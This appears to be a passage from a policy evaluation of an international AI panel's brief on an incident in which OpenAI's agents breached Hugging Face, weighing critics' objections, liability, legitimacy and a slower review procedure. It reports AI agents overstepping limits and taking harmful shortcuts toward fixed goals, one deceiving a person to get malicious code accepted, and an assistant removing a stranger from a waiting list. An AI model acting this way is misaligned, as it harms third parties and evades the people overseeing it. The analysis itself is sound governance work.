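They asked why the Panel had picked this incident, and why it had treated agents as a new class of problem instead of asking who built the system and why they had not secured it. The Panel could have chosen a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which IST considered more concerning because an agent had tried to deceive a real person to get malicious code accepted. IST also found the British institute's disclosure the most comprehensive of those available in early August, and using that case would have made the Panel less dependent on a company's evidence. Lu and Bengio describe a more ordinary case, in which an AI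 personal assistant removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to move its user up.

The Panel was justified in covering the incident, because it had promised in its July report to publish briefs "addressing developments as they arise", and because in OpenAI's case another company was actually harmed. But these reasons don't justify covering the incident alone. By comparing several cases, the Panel could have shown which causes they shared. IST did this in August and found that nobody had been monitoring the agents in real time in any of the incidents it examined.

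The argument about framing is more important. Tucker and colleagues say that the system did what its makers built it to do, and that developers should expect harmful shortcuts if they give agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways to reach it and enforce few rules. They accuse the Panel of shifting blame from the company to the model.

Parts of the brief answer its critics. In a passage they themselves quote, the Panel traces the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The press release gives neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, without naming OpenAI as the company that neglected it, and calls agents with their own goals the "more insidious and grave concern".

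The critics also go too far in treating the model as irrelevant. Lu and Bengio describe incidents at Anthropic in which an older model carried on after recognizing that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped. The incidents were separate, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that a company's choices about training matter as well as its choices about securing tests. Misalignment and corporate failure are compatible explanations, and Kapoor and Narayanan had proposed a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities a week before the brief. The Panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements, so it should have set out both readings and said what evidence would favour one over the other.

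The critics have the better case on language. The Panel explains that it uses words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand and does not mean to imply humanlike minds, but it goes beyond shorthand when it writes that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all". Fortune (2026) defends such language because it helps people without technical training understand the incident. That is a reasonable defence of a news article or a podcast, but in a scientific assessment the Panel could have described what the agents did without saying what they were willing to do. Salvaggio had made a similar complaint in Tech Policy Press about the July report.

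Tucker and colleagues also wanted more about legal liability and less about technical fixes. The Panel does discuss liability, calling it an established way to make companies pay for unsafe activity, but it warns that courts would struggle to decide what caused a harm and what counts as reasonable care. It also considers insurance and reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options. It could not have recommended liability without breaking its mandate. Liability would not remove the need for technical fixes, because a company that fears a lawsuit still needs to know which controls work.

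The complaint about openness is the hardest to answer. The Panel still has no public rules for settling disagreements among its members and has not published their interests. It promises on its web page to post updated versions of the brief there and list the earlier ones below, but the page has only the 21 September version. The Panel does not appear to have replied to the October article either.

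### Scores for three audiences

Nobody has surveyed these audiences, so the scores are estimates of how far the brief meets each standard for them. "Critics" here means people who see the incident mainly as a corporate failure.

| Audience | Credibility | Salience | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Moderate. Few can check the evidence, but both companies and METR agree on the main events. | Moderate. It reached leaders at a good moment, but the Panel did not link it to a particular decision. | Moderate for most, as 117 voted to appoint the members. Weak for the United States, which voted against. |
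| Researchers | Moderate. The Panel separates events from forecasts, but it gives no confidence terms and names no outside reviewers. | Moderate. METR's report has more detail on the incident, though the comparison with other industries is useful. | Weak. The Panel has not explained how it settles disputes, and the brief overlaps with two members' paper. |
| Critics | Weak. They accept that the breach happened but reject the explanation. | Weak. It covers liability, but they think it concentrates on technical controls. | Weak. Members' interests are not public, and a co-chair campaigns on the subject. |

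The score for salience with governments could have been higher. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) describes two bills that members of the US Congress introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down certain powerful systems. The FRONTIER Act's requirements would include independent audits and incident reports. The brief came out 60 days later, when legislators could still change either bill.

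OpenAI saw warning signs in May and failed to understand them, so a better off switch would have done little good until someone knew to use it. A finding about how long detection took, and whether audits or incident reports could have sped it up, would have been more useful to legislators than the statement that safeguards were "unravelling".

The Panel's legitimacy is likely to remain a problem while its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, campaigns. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given two days after the brief, he said that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions". On 8 October Bengio (2026) published an open letter headlined "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". The Panel needs evidence from these companies, and some of its members work for them. Bengio is entitled to his views, but a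 company that dislikes a finding can now point to the letter. The Panel could ask its co-chairs not to comment publicly on an incident while members are assessing it, and to let others do the drafting if they have already commented.

### A slower procedure

A better procedure need not have taken much longer, because the Panel could have done half of the work while it was drafting.

| Step | Extra time | Likely effect on the brief |
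|---|---|---|
| Publish the question and the reasons for choosing the incident. Ask members to declare related papers and interests. | None, alongside drafting | Readers would know about the overlap with Lu and Bengio's paper, and the Panel might have compared several incidents. |
| Send written questions to OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR. | None, alongside drafting | The Panel could list the questions that OpenAI declined to answer, for example about training. |
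| Have members rate each finding privately. | None, alongside drafting | Each finding would carry a confidence term and a count of dissenters. |
| Send the draft to six outsiders, including a security engineer, a liability lawyer and someone who rejects the misalignment reading. | Two weeks | The Panel would hear the main objections of 6 October before publication. |
| Answer the main comments in writing and trace each fact to its source. | One week | The Panel would state the limits of METR's review and remove words such as "willingly", or defend them. |
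| Edit the brief and compare the press release with it. | Three days | "Today" and "unravelling" would need evidence or would go. |

The brief would then have come out on 15 October instead of 21 September, 50 days after OpenAI's fuller account. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow by about 16% over those 24 days, but none of the brief's main findings depends on such a figure.

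The Panel would have missed High-Level Week, though, and much of the attention it brings. It could have avoided most of that loss by giving leaders a two-page note on 21 September with only the well-established facts, the limits of the evidence and the date of the full brief. Review would probably not have won over Tucker and colleagues, who think corporate liability is already enough reason to act, but it would have let governments separate these critics' objections about the evidence from those about what governments should do.
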